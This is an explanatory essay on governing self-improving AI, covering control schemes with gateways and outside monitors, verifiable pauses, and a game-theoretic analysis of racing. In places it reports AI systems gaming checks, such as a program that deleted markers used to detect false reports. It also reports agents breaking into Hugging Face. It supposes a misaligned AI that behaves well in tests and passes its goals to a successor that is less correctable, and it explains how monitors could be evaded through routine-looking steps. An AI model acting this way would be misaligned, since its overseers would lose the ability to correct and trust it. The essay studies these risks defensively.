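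One possible solution is to break a difficult judgment into parts that people can check, though someone still has to combine the parts. Another is to train agents on questions with known answers and hope that their judgment carries over to questions without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches unproven. They suggest testing them on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, to see whether AI helps non-experts reach the experts' answers.

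The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that already have tests, partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Agents can probably already do a lot of useful safety research on such failures, but people still have to decide whether the tests cover everything that matters.

### Limits on what AI may change by itself

A company could let AI do most of its research and still require human approval for the riskiest changes, but someone would have to define those changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Fixing a company's website or speeding up a single training run that nobody builds on doesn't meet this definition.

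Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from the real thing and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. When the Institute for Security and Technology announced this work, it noted that nobody had agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "When AI starts building itself", proposes a scale:

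| What the AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | An isolated system and logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and permissions, and outside tests |
| Does most of the research | A special license and continuous audits |
| Improves itself through the whole loop | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment |

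People would also have to approve every major change, and no single system could carry out the whole loop of proposing, making and evaluating changes. But a company could move down the scale quickly. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If a regulator took a year to issue a license, the company might have replaced the process under review by then.

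Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, describe how a company could enforce limits from one action to the next:

1. The AI works in a sealed environment and can act only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI. It records every action, keeps a copy of the record outside the company, and can stop the AI at any time.
2. Before a project starts, people sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. Changes to the training of the next model, or to the tests that will judge it, need a written case and human approval.
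3. A monitoring model from the same company checks every action. A monitor from a different developer must approve anything that isn't routine, and it checks a sample of the rest. It reports to an outside panel, which can go over the company's head to a government body.
4. Any monitor can freeze the work, but only a person on the outside panel can restart it.
5. People must approve every successor.

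The scheme would have prevented many of the problems in earlier experiments, such as the program that deleted the markers its developers used to detect false reports. Ginns and colleagues tested it on paper against five hypothetical incidents, based on things AI systems have done in real experiments, and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. Nobody has yet tried it on a company's research.

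The scheme depends heavily on what people label as routine. If the outside monitor samples 1% of routine actions and the AI carries out a harmful plan in 100 routine-looking steps, the monitor has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them, but that step might look harmless by itself. The company's own monitor would see every step, but it might have the same blind spots as the AI it was checking. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that outside checks become less effective when the evaluators share blind spots. It recommends linking each accepted change to its source, the evidence for it, and everything that later depends on it. People could then find every version that had inherited a fault, such as the instruction to skip certificate checks.

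False alarms could be an even bigger practical problem. If agents took 10 million actions a day and the monitors wrongly stopped one in 100,000, the outside panel would have to handle 100 freezes a day and might start approving restarts without looking closely. A company would also have to let a rival's model inspect its most valuable research, and Ginns and colleagues concede that this would require either the company's consent or a law.

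### A pause that others can verify

Ginns and colleagues designed their scheme for a world without a moratorium because they see no sign of the international agreement it would require. Others still want strict limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments in September 2026 to limit recursive self-improvement. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) made a similar appeal for the Future of Life Institute.

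In an Anthropic post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the *option* to slow down or pause AI development, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. They expect that Anthropic would do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause.

Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Their agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. The hardest part would be verifying that every company had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs have many other uses. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and still not know whether those chips were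 serving customers or training the next model. Countries have verified compliance with nuclear missile treaties, but Anthropic points out that building the infrastructure and trust to do so took decades.

Companies are also reluctant to show outsiders what inspectors would need to see. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic removed the best evidence from a METR assessment that it had commissioned. Under a verified pause, the inspectors might represent Anthropic's competitors.

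Willison (2026) quotes an objection by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown but thinks Anthropic is being inconsistent. Howard argues that if the company with the best model wants a slowdown, it should stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He says the frontier then wouldn't advance, and no company would gain too much power. This is a fair challenge, since Anthropic could do it without waiting for a treaty. But the frontier would advance again once a rival used the model to build a better one. Favaro and Clark similarly say that a company pausing alone would mainly change who is in the lead.

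Before agreeing to a pause, governments could prepare for one by monitoring automated AI research. This monitoring would be useful even if nobody ever paused. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares proposals for it to fitting a car with pedals and sensors, so that people can slow down or change course in a crisis.

### What people expect self-improvement to produce

Before ending a pause, people would have to agree that it was safe to continue. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a workshop that October where a group tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list.

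Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks the group had at least three outcomes in mind. The mildest is a much stronger version of present AI, which would easily break into computers and prove theorems but would affect the physical world only through existing connections. Better computer security would help a lot against it. A more extreme possibility is AI that runs robot factories, builds new ones and sends out probes, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.

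The most extreme case is an AI that people can't understand at all. Even if it asked for their opinion, they wouldn't know enough about its plans to give a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey.

Human approval would be worth little in such a world. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a computer that labeled someone "high-risk" without clearly explaining why. Judges know far more about bail than anyone would about a superhuman AI's case for an even more powerful successor. Conitzer doesn't know which of the three outcomes is most likely, and isn't sure that anyone has thought about it enough. He wants a clear way to think about the question before anyone starts.

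He also doubts that automated alignment research can avoid the problem. If people hand over all of it, the AI they hand it to is "the last bit of alignment work we do", and the outcome then depends on whether they got that system right. The main exception would be an AI that could simulate people faithfully and so, in effect, keep consulting them. Supporters of automated research can reply that people would hand over the work gradually and could check each generation of AI for mistakes. That's better than handing it over all at once, but it only delays the last piece of human work, and people might not recognize that piece when they reach it.

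### Whether to start if someone else might

Many people describe the race to build self-improving AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, they end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer worked out when this description is accurate, using a two-player game in which each side decides whether to start.

A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 and nothing from the other player's project. Each project also does an expected damage of *r* to both players. If the risks add up, the results are as follows, with player A's result first:

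| | B starts | B doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A doesn't start** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

The risks might not add up. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in disaster or never does, in which case a second project makes no difference to the danger. If both players start, each then gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. Conitzer's examples come out like this for either player:

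| Damage, and whether it adds up | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both gain by starting |
| r = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| r = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Nobody should start |
| r = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

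When the risks add together, starting changes your result by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so starting is the better choice if r is below 1. But if r is above 1/2, both players do worse when both start than when neither does. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

When the risks don't add up, the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is below 1, both players start and both gain. If r is above 1, each player does best to hold back as long as the other does, but to start if the other starts, since the damage will happen anyway and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

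Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second project does half as much extra damage as the first, the same arithmetic gives a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, no one has a reason to start a project.

These results change if the players are rivals. Conitzer sets the effect of the other player's success at zero and says that a different number wouldn't matter for the argument. A different number wouldn't change which choice is better for you, but it can change whether both players end up worse off than if neither had started. Suppose r is 1/2, the risk is the same whether one player starts or both do, and the other player's success lowers your payoff by 1. You get 1/2 if only you start, −3/2 if only the other player does, −1/2 if both do, and 0 if neither does. Starting is better for each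 player whatever the other does, so both start and get −1/2 instead of 0, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma after all. Companies and governments that are afraid of falling behind may well be in this position.

The requirements for a pause depend on which game the developers are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, so reliable inspections might be enough. If the risks add up and r is above 1, a developer who understands the danger would stop without any agreement.

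Developers may also disagree about r. One who believes it's 1/4 will start regardless of what others do. If a second project adds no further risk, a rival who believes r is 3/2 will then start too, because they expect a payoff of −1/2 from starting and −3/2 from holding back. Persuading the first developer that r is higher could therefore do more than any promise from the rival.

Conitzer illustrates the Stag Hunt with two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. They are used to lighting tiny candles. When the shops suddenly sell only huge ones, each neighbor expects the other to keep lighting candles. Neither would light a huge candle if they lived there alone.

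### If the AI's goals are slightly wrong

An AI that was meant to learn without hurting anyone might end up wanting only to learn. It could still behave well in tests, because hurting people there would teach it nothing.

Automated alignment research relies on the agents doing it wanting the right answer, or at least having no stake in how the successor turns out. A knowledge-seeking AI might choose the experiments that teach it most over the ones most likely to reveal a danger. It could also treat its successor's excessive curiosity as healthy, and if it protects its own goals, it would have a reason to pass them on. It could still do excellent work on flattery or invented facts, because tests would catch most failures there. But the ten failures that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied do not include a willingness to hurt people to get information. Researchers could look for this weakness by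 training a slightly wrong goal into a research agent, having it align a small model, and checking whether reviewers who don't know about the goal discover it.

The gateway scheme assumes much less about the AI's goals. An order to stop works equally well on a kind AI and a dangerous one, provided that the AI can't get around the gateway. But people and monitors have to notice a problem before they give the order. For example, the AI might propose a training run that would make its successor a better scientist and slightly less willing to accept correction. If the written case and the tests covered only the scientific gains, people would probably approve the run. A monitor without goals of its own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, would have no reason to side with the AI, but it would still have to notice the change.

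Pausing AI development doesn't require any assumptions about the goals future models would have. But a pause wouldn't correct the models already running, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without building a successor. It would give researchers time to discover that an AI's goal was slightly wrong, and to change it while people could still switch the AI off. If they only improved its scores on existing tests, the next model could have the same flawed goal.
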